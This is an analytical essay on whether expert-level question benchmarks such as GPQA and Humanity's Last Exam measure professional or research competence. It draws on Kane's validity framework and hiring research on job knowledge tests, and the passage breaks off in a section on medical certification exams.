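# Does Expert-Level Question Answering Measure Professional or Research Competence?

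## Expert question sets from MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a collection of 2,500 very hard academic questions with known answers, which AI developers and outside testers use to compare models. The Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, and Scale AI, an American company that sells data for training and testing AI, released it in January 2025. Together with the HLE Contributors Consortium, the people who supplied the questions, the two organisations described it in the journal *Nature*. Their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), includes a sample question about hummingbirds. Unlike the other birds in their order, hummingbirds have a small oval bone on each side, embedded in the sheet of tendon by which a tail muscle attaches. The test-taker must give the number of paired tendons that this bone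 supports.

When a model answers biology questions that few biologists could answer offhand, and questions of similar difficulty in mathematics, chemistry and ancient languages, people commonly conclude that it has expert knowledge. Many also conclude that it could do an expert's work, such as treating patients or running a laboratory. "Humanity's Last Exam" presents its question set as a common reference point for scientists and policymakers to judge AI, so a wrong reading of the scores could mislead people well outside the companies that build the models.

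The hummingbird question is a closed question, meaning that it has one fixed answer and a person or program can mark a reply right or wrong without exercising judgement. The answer key is the list of answers that the test's makers treat as correct. An expert question set is a collection of closed questions that specialists have written and that should require at least graduate-level knowledge. The appeal is mostly practical, since every model faces the same questions and nobody has to pay experts to mark the answers each time a company releases a new one.

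In research on exams, construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability that people say it measures. A test can be valid for one claim but not another. A spelling test, for example, measures spelling well but is a poor measure of the ability to write novels, even though most novelists can spell. People can take a high HLE score to mean that a model can answer closed academic questions at expert level, or make the more ambitious claim that it has the competence of a working professional or researcher.

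Question sets also become saturated, meaning that the leading models all score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Since 2020, saturation has driven most of the changes in how people design these tests.

### MMLU and GPQA

Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web history of such tests, begins with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a September 2020 set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Its first author, Dan Hendrycks, later worked on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) at the Center for AI Safety. MMLU's subjects range from elementary mathematics to law so that a model could not do well by being good at only one. Leading models scored above 90% by 2024.

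MMLU's breadth did not prevent models from seeing its questions, or close variants of them, before the test. Exam questions circulate on the web, where developers gather much of their training text, so a model might have trained on some of them. MMLU-Pro, a harder edition, has 12,000 questions with ten answer options each, according to the list of tests on the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers. Blind guessing scores 10% on average with ten options, compared with 25% with the original's four. Models soon passed 90% on MMLU-Pro as well, despite its harder format.

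Scores on mathematics questions also rose quickly. In Scale AI's announcement of HLE's first results, Hendrycks recalled that when he released MATH, a set of competition problems, in 2021, the best model scored below 10%. Three years later scores were above 90%, which few people had predicted. Hendrycks declined to guess how long HLE would remain difficult for models.

David Rein and seven colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in November 2023. It changed who wrote the questions and who tried to answer them. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote new multiple-choice questions, and other specialists in the same field checked them by trying to answer them. Skilled people from outside the field then tried the questions with unrestricted access to the web.

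Artificial Analysis reports that experts with PhDs scored 65% and skilled non-experts scored 34%. Guessing among four options would earn 25%, so intelligence and a search engine helped the non-experts only a little, and the 31-point gap is decent evidence that the questions require training in the field. MMLU's format provides no such evidence. The experts' score is harder to interpret, because they missed about a third of the questions and some of those misses may reflect faults in the questions or the answer key rather than mistakes by the experts.

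Testers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Developers publish their own scores, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares them with its own test runs. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' leaderboard with 96.3%, and it scored 96.1% at another setting. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, from the company's line of faster and cheaper models, scored 95.3%.

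GPQA Diamond can no longer reliably rank the leading models. For a test with *n* questions and a share *p* of right answers, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.963 and *n* = 198, the margin is about 2.6 percentage points, but the three leading entries lie within one point of each other, or two questions. The top model misses about seven questions, and if the answer key is wrong on a few of those, there is almost nothing left to measure. On 4 September 2026, less than three years after GPQA's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test results, citing saturation.

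A saturated test is no longer useful for ranking models, but saturation does not make its results false. Models now answer GPQA's questions correctly far more often than the PhD-level specialists did, and differences between the Diamond subset and the full set are too small to explain the margin. The claim of expert-level performance on closed questions in three sciences rests on a measured comparison with humans, which most claims of this kind lack.

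### How the makers built HLE

HLE kept the closed format but made the questions harder, using submissions from specialists around the world. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. A $500,000 prize pool helped attract them, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, which may have been a stronger incentive for young academics than a $500 prize.

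Contributors had to submit the question, its answer, a detailed written solution, the subject, and their own name and institution. The question had to be original, or at least a non-trivial synthesis of published work, and precise enough that specialists would accept a single answer. The answer had to be hard to find with a quick web search and short enough for a program to mark. In the finished set, 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with five or more options, and the rest require an exact reply such as a number or a name. About 14% require the model to understand an image as well as the text.

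HLE's rules also barred open-ended questions, questions that depend on subjective interpretation, and anything related to weapons of mass destruction. The ban on open-ended questions was meant to allow automatic marking, but it also excludes much of what experts do for a living. There is no answer key for a structural engineer choosing between two workable designs or a historian deciding which archive to spend a month in, so HLE could not include such questions however hard they were.

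Each submission then went to several leading models of the time, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the models answered correctly, the system rejected the question. A multiple-choice question passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing. When a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to alter the question, for instance by changing the number of options, to make lucky answers rarer. The system logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed, fewer than one in five. This model filter makes every later score harder to interpret, because it selects questions that those particular models happened to get wrong.

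Human reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then assessed the questions. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help contributors improve it. About 6,000 candidate questions remained after this round. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers approved questions one by one. Scale AI reported that the first public release had 3,000 questions. Outsiders could then report errors during a public review, and the version that the HLE consortium described in Nature has 2,500. Later audits still found disputed answers in the key. The organisers also keep a private set of questions. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably trained on the public ones.

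Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, followed by biology and medicine (11%), computer science and AI (10%), physics (9%), the humanities and social sciences (9%), chemistry (7%) and engineering (4%), with other subjects making up the remaining 9%. The makers deliberately favoured mathematics because they believed hard mathematical problems test reasoning that carries over to other fields. As a result, a model that answered every mathematics question correctly and no others would score 41%, compared with 11% for one that did the same in biology and medicine. The overall HLE score is therefore weak evidence about competence in any one profession, and for medicine or law the breakdown by subject matters more.

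The sample questions in the Nature paper also differ a lot in what they require. One involves translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. Another involves identifying which syllables of a verse in Psalm 104 end in a consonant, according to recent scholarship on one medieval tradition of pronouncing Hebrew. Like the hummingbird question, both depend on knowledge that few people have.

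A sample question from computer science is quite different. It describes a random process on a graph, a network of points joined by lines. The process starts with a pair of neighbouring points, and at each step one of the two, picked at random, jumps to a random neighbour of the other. The solver must say for which of five classes of graph the process always settles into visiting every possible pair equally often. The question includes all the definitions. A solver can notice that every jump is as likely as the jump that undoes it, which makes equal visiting a stable state, and then has to work out on which graphs the process can get from any pair to any other. A good undergraduate could follow the argument, though finding it unaided is harder. Adding a point for this question to a point for the hummingbird bone mixes two rather different abilities in one score.

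HLE has no human results comparable to GPQA's. The main table in the Nature paper lists only models, and a fair human baseline would be hard to construct because no one person commands more than a hundred subjects. When the HLE consortium wrote of a gap between models and the "expert human frontier", it was comparing models with the combined knowledge of all its contributors, each in their own speciality. An individual expert would presumably do badly on the whole exam. HLE therefore demands broader knowledge than any profession expects of its members, but it tests only question answering, and professions also require other abilities.

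### Scores on HLE and HLE-Diamond

Every model initially scored below 10%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7%, and o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 8.0%. The HLE consortium noted that the scores were low partly because the set excluded questions that models could answer. The scores were above zero largely because models answer inconsistently and sometimes get a question right on a second attempt. The consortium therefore warned against treating small changes near zero as progress.

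Scores on Humanity's Last Exam soon rose substantially. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 21.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 25.3%. The consortium listed these models separately because their developers could have seen the public questions before releasing the models. In 2026, Artificial Analysis measured 55.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was for a time the highest score on its list for the full question set.

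The makers' own language became more modest over the same period. In the January 2025 preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) presented the set as the "final" closed-ended academic benchmark. The Nature version, published a year later, omits that word from its abstract and mostly uses the abbreviation HLE instead of the full name.

By October 2026, Humanity's Last Exam had a 1,000-question successor, HLE-Diamond. The same two organisations cleaned and refined the original questions with help from research communities, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, which separates two abilities that the original exam combined in a single score. Artificial Analysis runs the test without tools such as web search or code execution.

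On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond in its index and published first results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%.

| Model | Question set | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HLE | 2.7% | HLE consortium |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HLE | 4.1% | HLE consortium |
| o1 | HLE | 8.0% | HLE consortium |
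| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HLE | 21.6% | HLE consortium |
| GPT-5 | HLE | 25.3% | HLE consortium |
| Claude Fable 5 | HLE | 55.5% | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | HLE-Diamond | 60% | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6 Astra | HLE-Diamond | 64% | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HLE-Diamond | 68% | Artificial Analysis |

The HLE-Diamond rows are not directly comparable with the HLE rows because the makers changed the questions. Some of the rise from 55.5% to 68% could come from removing faulty questions that no model could have scored on.

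The scores on each half are more informative than the totals. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but they scored 58% and 50% on knowledge, so all of Opus 5.5's lead comes from the knowledge questions. By the formula above, each total has a margin of error of about three points, which leaves some doubt about which model is better overall. The gap between reasoning and knowledge scores is far too large to be noise. Of the 320 questions that Opus 5.5 missed, about 210 were knowledge questions.

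Humanity's Last Exam gives its largest share of questions to mathematics, which suggests that reasoning problems were expected to stay difficult for longer. Instead, models have improved faster on those problems, and much of the remaining difficulty lies in obscure facts like the one in the hummingbird question. If scores rise from 68% towards 90%, much of the gain will have to come from better recall of such facts. A working specialist would often look them up, so the extra points may add less to professional usefulness than the earlier ones did. This argument is weaker for research, because knowing an obscure fact without having to look it up sometimes helps a researcher notice a connection.

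Opus 5.5 lost first place on HLE-Diamond within three weeks. In November 2026, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The HLE consortium wrote that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed, verifiable questions and command of current scientific knowledge. But high accuracy would "not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities", because the set consists of structured academic problems and leaves out open-ended research and creative problem-solving. The consortium hoped that HLE would hasten a move to more open-ended tests.

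### Epoch AI on what comes after the classic recipe

In May 2026, between the first HLE scores and HLE-Diamond, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* declared this way of making tests obsolete. It describes tests that meet four conditions: the tasks are text only, an expert can do them within hours, the answers are easy to grade, and human experts still do better than AI. GPQA met all four when it appeared, and the essay treats its saturation as the typical case. It argues that such tests have become very hard to make because models now do well on almost any task of this kind, so test-makers who want to find out something new have to give up at least one condition.

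Dropping the text-only restriction is the easiest option. Epoch's staff gave models a photograph of the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, along with the instruction manual, and asked them to name the step in which each part first appears. Top models scored around 40%. Epoch had no strong human baseline, but light trials suggested that people could finish in well under half an hour. Such a test can still be graded against an answer key, and one person can put it together in a week.

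A second option is to keep fixed answers and make the tasks much longer. One way is to fill a model's input with data and ask it to keep track of it all, but this may soon become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80% on one such test, where earlier models had stayed below 40%. The essay considers games more promising, especially card games such as Magic: The Gathering, which need strategy and rely little on vision. People become good at a game over many rounds, so the test would measure whether a model improves over a long series of games. Very large programming projects are another candidate, such as writing a C compiler that matches the ones in common use.

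Epoch would also accept answers that are hard to grade. This proposal departs furthest from the closed question because it drops the answer key and returns to expensive human judgement. To keep that judgement honest, Epoch suggests using institutions in which people already assess each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the human contestants' solutions, and it went so smoothly that few people remarked on it. A model's work could likewise compete for publication in a law review, a short-story prize or a best-paper award at a conference. Of Epoch's proposals, this one bears most directly on professional competence, because the judges would be the people who decide what counts as good work in the field.

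The last option is to set tasks that go beyond what human experts have achieved. Epoch's own *FrontierMath: Open Problems* collects mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a program can check a proposed solution without anyone knowing the answer beforehand. Optimisation tasks such as AlgoTune work in a similar way. AlgoTune measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs, and the score can keep rising after the model has matched the best human effort.

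HLE-Diamond is only a partial counterexample to Epoch's essay. It mostly keeps the old format, and its best overall score in October was still 32 points short of perfect. But the essay is about reasoning tests, and models from two rival companies had already reached 78% on the reasoning half. Most of the remaining room for improvement is in the knowledge half. Producing the questions also took nearly a thousand contributors and half a million dollars in prizes, so the old format may still work for obscure knowledge, but it is no longer cheap.

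Some test-makers instead ask easy questions to see how reliably models answer them correctly, as in Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI expects trick questions, at least, to have limited practical relevance, because a model working on a larger task will often catch its own mistake. Epoch AI also does not want testers to abandon reasoning tests for trials of complete, real-world jobs. Models still fail at some of those jobs, but the failure alone does not show whether the model was unable to reason through a problem or something else went wrong. A test that isolates reasoning can help distinguish the two.

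## The argument from a question score to competence

### Public claims built on question scores

When Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, Google executives Pichai, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu (2025) wrote in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that the model "demonstrates PhD-level reasoning with top scores on" HLE (37.5%) and GPQA Diamond (91.9%). After listing a few more results, they concluded that it was "highly capable at solving complex problems" in subjects such as science and mathematics, and highly reliable.

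News outlets repeated or strengthened the claim. Fortune (2025) wrote that GPQA Diamond "tests PhD-level scientific reasoning". The Independent's *New Google AI posts top marks in 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2025) went far beyond what HLE's makers claim, describing the test as "designed to identify artificial superintelligence", meaning AI that matches or surpasses humans.

Officials have drawn similar conclusions. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, announced that AI had "far surpassed PhD-level expertise in chemistry and biology". It cited two private question sets on general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with biology PhDs average 40–50% on the biology set, and a model first beat them in 2024. As further evidence, the institute says in its full report that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing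 protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the report as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation", so readers will probably trust its wording more than a company's.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported in September 2024 that o1 was the first model to beat experts with PhDs, whom OpenAI had recruited, on the GPQA Diamond questions. It warned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only "more proficient in solving some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve". Eleven months later, according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that talking to GPT-5 felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert" in any topic. Altman was describing an impression and cited no score, but he did not repeat OpenAI's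 earlier caveat.

Researchers often make the same inference, though less prominently. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they mostly report results as if a good score on mathematics problems were the same thing as mathematical ability.

### Kane's account of validity

Michael Kane, an American specialist in testing, developed a way to examine such claims. A test can be valid for one claim and not for another, so Kane asks anyone who draws a conclusion from a score to write out the steps that lead to that conclusion and give evidence for each. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the method, sets out four steps. The first goes from what the candidate did to a score, the second from the score to how well the candidate performs in test conditions generally, the third from there to performance in real life, and the fourth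 to a decision, such as whether to let the candidate practise.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the account to AI and write it as M ∧ A → I, where M is the measured score, I is the conclusion, and A is the set of assumptions needed to get from M to I. Their procedure is to state the conclusion, list the assumptions, collect evidence for and against each, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. More ambitious conclusions need more assumptions, any of which could be false.

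The argument from a question score to expert competence needs at least five:

1. The answers marked as right are right.
2. The score reflects the model's ability to answer questions of this kind.
3. The questions represent the knowledge of the field.
4. Expert work needs that knowledge.
5. The model can apply the knowledge unprompted over a long task.

Someone who is 90% sure of each of the five assumptions, given the ones before it, should be only about 59% sure that all five are true (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If one is false, the model may still be competent, but the score is no longer a good reason to think so.

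### How well each assumption holds

Errors in the answer key are the least serious problem for a broad claim about competence. A model that answers correctly loses a point when the key is wrong, so these errors mostly make a good model look slightly worse. Marking can also introduce errors on HLE, because a right answer can take different forms, such as a fraction or a decimal. HLE used another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to judge whether each reply matched the key. Mistakes of a few percent matter a lot when ranking the leading models, but they hardly affect a judgment about whether a model is anywhere near expert level.

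Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together suffice for a score to reflect ability on further questions of the same kind. The questions are independent of the model, which rules out training on them, they are drawn independently from a single source, and there are enough of them. HLE's 2,500 questions are plenty, and its private set offers some check on training. The problem is the source, because HLE uses questions that contributors thought of and that several models of the time failed. Strictly, a score supports predictions only about more questions selected in that way.

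Even a small change in where test items come from can noticeably change scores. Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known test of sorting photographs into categories, following the original method as closely as they could. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, and the researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were collected.

Whether the questions represent the field is much more doubtful. Designers of professional exams usually start from the profession. Kane's *The Role of Licensure Tests* (The Bar Examiner, 2005) describes how the makers of a bar exam, which American lawyers must pass before they practise, can survey new lawyers about their work and weight the topics accordingly. HLE's makers started from what contributors sent in and what the models got wrong. Their guidelines also allowed questions on "trivia and local customs".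 This is a reasonable way to find hard questions, but it doesn't weight topics by their importance to the field.

The problem extends well beyond HLE. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 tests of language models from leading conferences. Only 17.1% of the tests drew any items at random from a defined range of tasks, and 12.3% used only data that was already easy to get. Choosing items for convenience can distort results in ways that are easy to overlook. For instance, a school mathematics contest that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score may not predict success on problems with awkward numbers.

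We can fairly assume that a person who answers the hardest questions in a field can also answer the ordinary ones. The assumption is less safe for models, because Kelly and colleagues found that models near the top of such tests still occasionally fail elementary tasks.

Expert work needs some of the knowledge that these sets test. Kane argues that a licensing exam should concentrate on knowledge whose absence would cause harm, and quotes a description of the ideal topic as "uncommon but harmful if missed". A question about drug interactions would fit that description, but a question about how many tendons a hummingbird's tail bone supports would not. Test companies also seem to recognise the limits of these sets. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis had nine tests in its main index and listed HLE-Diamond under "General", with separate tests for science, coding and knowledge work.

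### What the author of a closed question has already done

The assumption about long tasks is the most demanding. One of HLE's sample questions shows a reaction in which heat turns a chain-like molecule into the methyl ester of endiandric acid B, a compound with several joined rings. The question describes three steps. In the first two, part of the chain closes into a ring, and in the last, two parts of the molecule join to form more rings. The solver only has to give the exact type of each step, in a notation the question also supplies.

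A chemist who came across this reaction in the laboratory would also have to notice that it was worth explaining, identify the product, find out what others knew about similar reactions and work out how many steps the reaction took. They would then have to decide what evidence would settle the matter and test their explanation, perhaps by trying to isolate the intermediate molecule.

Whoever writes a closed question has therefore already chosen the problem, picked out the relevant facts and decided what counts as an answer, and the result is checked against an answer key. Some questions leave part of this work to the solver. In the hummingbird example, the solver has to supply a fact but knows exactly which one is needed.

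Bar exams deliberately leave out the same work. A trial can last for months, but an exam question about one can take a minute. For example, a prosecutor has just asked a witness a question, and the candidate must pick the best of four responses. The Bar Examiner article defends this on the grounds that the exam is meant to test only some critical parts of the job. Candidates must separately complete years of legal education, which can include projects that take months.

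### The case for the inference

The best argument for taking the scores seriously is that experts need knowledge. A doctor who does not know the signs of sepsis will not think to look them up when a patient has them. GPQA's results support this, since web access helped skilled non-experts little.

Different abilities also tend to improve together from one model to the next. According to Pichai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor on every major test, including closed questions and fixing faults in real software. It also came first in a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. A buyer who had seen only the question scores would have correctly guessed that the new model was better at the other tasks.

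Older evidence for this comes from image recognition. Models scored lower on a rebuilt version of ImageNet, but their order stayed the same. Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 models on other sets of pictures and found that the ImageNet ranking carried over almost perfectly. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supported claims about which models were better but was a poor guide to how often a model would be right elsewhere. However, all of these tests involved sorting pictures, and answering chemistry questions differs from doing chemistry much more than these tests differ from one another.

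Closed questions also avoid serious problems with the obvious alternative, watching people work and grading them. Graders who meet a candidate know the candidate's age, race and accent, and Kane considers it practically impossible to keep such things from influencing a subjective judgement. Performance also varies a great deal between similar tasks. After three years of trying to develop a reliable bedside test for medical students, the American National Board of Medical Examiners compared pairs of ratings in which different observers had watched the same student with different patients. The observers agreed no more often than they would have by chance. A test needs many tasks to average out such variation, and real professional tasks are slow and expensive. A tester can set thousands of closed questions and mark the same answers the same way every time.

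Users mostly care about their own tasks, but nobody can test a model on every task someone might give it. For this reason, Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that broad scores can be useful, although they are otherwise wary of claims about general abilities.

### The case against

"PhD-level" describes an absolute standard, but the ImageNet evidence is about how models rank against each other. The best available model at designing experiments can still be worse at it than a second-year doctoral student. To show that a model meets that standard, researchers have to compare it with experts on the work itself.

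The phrase also relies on a link between knowledge and skill that holds for people. A person who does well on GPQA has usually spent years in a laboratory or research group, learning the facts along with other skills, such as how to rescue a failing project. Their score is a decent sign of those skills because the same training produced both. A model can learn the facts from text without the rest of the training, so its score is a weaker sign. It may have acquired the other skills another way, but the question score cannot show that.

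The argument that abilities tend to rise together has a similar weakness. Models probably improve on many tests at once partly because developers use more computing power and better data. This can produce a strong correlation between question scores and performance on software work, even if the questions test nothing that software work needs. In that case, the correlation would weaken if a developer trained a model specifically to answer exam questions.

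Separate evidence for each step may also fail to support the whole argument. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that one study may test a bare model on legal questions while another tests lawyers who use a product built on that model. Both studies can be sound, and both may use the term "legal reasoning", yet the first may not help explain the second's results. Good answers to questions that supply the relevant law are equally consistent with general legal ability and with a narrower skill at that format, and more questions in the same format will not show which explanation is right.

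Reynolds gives an example of what can happen when people skip a step. Companies that sell legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because the tools looked up documents before answering. The companies had inferred how the tools would perform from how they worked. The inference sounded plausible, but when Magesh and colleagues tested such tools, they found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

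Such checks are uncommon. Fewer than 10% of the tests that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% came with a comparison to a more realistic setting.

HLE's makers accept most of this. They say a high score would show only how well a model handles closed questions and current scientific knowledge. Besides the caveat about autonomous research, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* states that a high score alone would not suggest artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to do almost any intellectual task that people can. So by the makers' account, The Independent's description of the test is wrong.

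None of these objections shows that models lack professional or research competence.

### Necessary, predictive and sufficient

People who argue about question scores often have different claims in mind, and the same evidence can support one while refuting another.

The most modest claim is that competence requires a high score. Kane makes this claim about bar exams, whose scores measure abilities that are "necessary, but not sufficient" for good practice. A lawyer who does not know contract law puts clients at risk, although knowing it does not make a lawyer a good negotiator. A model that scored low but did excellent expert work would be evidence against the claim. This could well happen if the model could look up what it did not know, especially if the test was full of obscure facts. Kane also warns that higher exam scores need not mean better work once they are above the level that practice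 requires. This is a reason to doubt that a rise from 90% to 96% on GPQA Diamond matters much to an employer.

A bolder claim is that scores predict competence, meaning that models with higher scores tend to do better work. This can be true even if every current model falls short of a professional. It can also be true across a wide range of models but not among the highest-scoring ones, whose scores are too close together to predict much. Kane thought this claim almost impossible to test for lawyers, partly because those who fail the bar exam never practise. With AI, researchers can give the same work to high-scoring and low-scoring models and compare the results.

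The strongest claim is that any model with a high score can do the job. One clear case of a high-scoring model that cannot do the work refutes this as a general rule. Calling a model a "PhD-level expert" because of its question scores requires something close to this claim. A weaker claim, that scores predict competence to some degree, is enough to justify choosing the higher-scoring of two models for a trial at work.

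## How well written exams predict performance in human professions

Despite Kane's doubts, researchers have tried to test whether exam scores predict good work in law, medicine and many other jobs. They compare the scores with a criterion, which is a measure of the job performance the test should predict, such as a supervisor's rating or the death rate among a doctor's patients. The correlation between the two is called the validity coefficient. It is 0 when scores don't predict performance and 1 when they predict it perfectly.

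### What a coefficient of 0.3 or 0.4 means

In research on hiring, scores on even the best single tests correlate with job performance at only about 0.4. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that the scores account for, which is 9% for a correlation of 0.3 and 16% for 0.4.

The coefficient can be converted into the probability that, of two workers picked at random, the one with the higher score does the job better. If scores and performance follow bell curves, this probability is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the coefficient and the angle is in radians. A coefficient of 0.3 gives about 60% and 0.4 gives about 63%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

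An employer who hires hundreds of people can gain a lot from a predictive advantage of that size, but a client learns little about whether a particular lawyer is good from the lawyer's exam score alone.

### Job knowledge tests and work samples

Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998) was the standard reference for decades. It summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing workers, using meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Job knowledge tests, which ask about the facts and procedures of a particular job, correlated 0.48 with job performance. Work sample tests, in which applicants carry out part of the job, correlated 0.54. Both suit only people who already have some training or experience in the work.

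A job knowledge test is the closest human equivalent of asking a model closed questions in a professional field, and a work sample is the closest equivalent of giving it a piece of the work. In 2022, Paul Sackett and three other psychologists revised the estimates of how well each predicts job performance, which changed how the two compare. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents the old and new estimates side by side. The last column below gives the revised coefficient's range across settings, excluding the highest and lowest tenth.

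| Predictor | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Middle 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| General cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

On the revised figures, job knowledge tests predict performance at least as well as having people do a sample of the work, though the ranges overlap too much to be sure that knowledge tests are better. They are among the best predictors on record, and far better than years of experience.

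It is less clear how much this helps the case for expert question sets. Sackett and colleagues found that measures built for a particular job tend to predict performance better than measures of general traits. Their estimate for general cognitive ability fell more than that for any other common test except work samples, and a meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century put it lower still, at 0.23. Humanity's Last Exam does not cover any particular job, so 0.40 is probably too high an estimate for it.

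The figures in the table are also higher than the correlations researchers observed. Supervisors disagree about who is good at a job, which makes the observed correlation weaker than the real one. To correct for this, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, a measure of how closely different supervisors agree. Sackett and colleagues generally assumed a reliability of 0.60, which raises an observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.39.

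### Range restriction

Newer data account for some of the changes since 1998, but the revision's main argument concerns a different correction for range restriction. Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when researchers can study only people who passed a selection. Without the low scorers, the remaining scores are close together, so other differences between people, such as effort or luck, outweigh the small differences in score.

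Suppose researchers find a correlation of 0.30 between exam scores and performance among licensed practitioners. Suppose also that scores in the full pool of applicants had a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, 1.5 times as large. The usual formula, known as Thorndike's Case II, estimates the correlation in the full pool as

*ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

where *r* is the observed correlation and *u* is the applicants' standard deviation divided by the practitioners'. Here the top is 1.5 × 0.30 = 0.45 and the bottom is √1.1125 ≈ 1.055, so the corrected correlation is about 0.43. In the bet on pairs, the chance of winning rises from 60% to 64%.

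The formula assumes that the exam alone decided who got in. It also assumes that a given difference in scores corresponds to the same difference in performance across the whole range, including among people whose performance was never observed because they never got to practise.

Researchers disagree about when to apply a correction like this. They can test applicants and later measure the performance of those who were hired, or they can test people who already work there. About 80% of the studies behind the meta-analyses used existing workers, for whom there are no applicant scores to compare. Earlier researchers therefore took the average restriction from studies of applicants and applied it to every study. Sackett and colleagues argue that this inflated the results, because employers had usually hired the existing workers by methods only loosely related to the test. They recommend leaving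 the correlation uncorrected, and acknowledging that it is probably too low, unless there is a credible estimate of how widely applicants' scores varied.

Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, reply that missing data about applicants does not mean there was no restriction. They cite older meta-analyses in which both kinds of study gave roughly equal coefficients, which would be odd if one kind had much more restriction than the other. They would estimate the applicants' spread by taking the spread among job applicants nationally and reducing it somewhat, since applicants for any one job resemble each other more than applicants in general do.

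The correction makes a moderate difference. Sackett and colleagues expect existing workers' scores to be at least 90% as spread out as applicants' scores, and at 90% the formula raises a correlation of 0.30 to 0.33. Oh and colleagues report an average of around 70% for cognitive tests, which would raise it to 0.41. These estimates are rough because selection by methods other than the test strictly requires a different formula.

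The two sides disagree less about licensing exams. These exams keep low scorers out of the profession, and Sackett and colleagues accept that the correction generally matters when a test helped select the people under study. Researchers would still have to measure the spread of scores among all candidates, because the 1.5 in the example is an assumption. Candidates can also resit, so a pass mark does not exclude everyone who first scores below it.

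### Medicine

The best evidence that a written exam can predict professional performance comes from American hospitals. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating inpatients. It linked their scores on the certification exam, a test of medical knowledge, to 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. It compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for the patients' characteristics.

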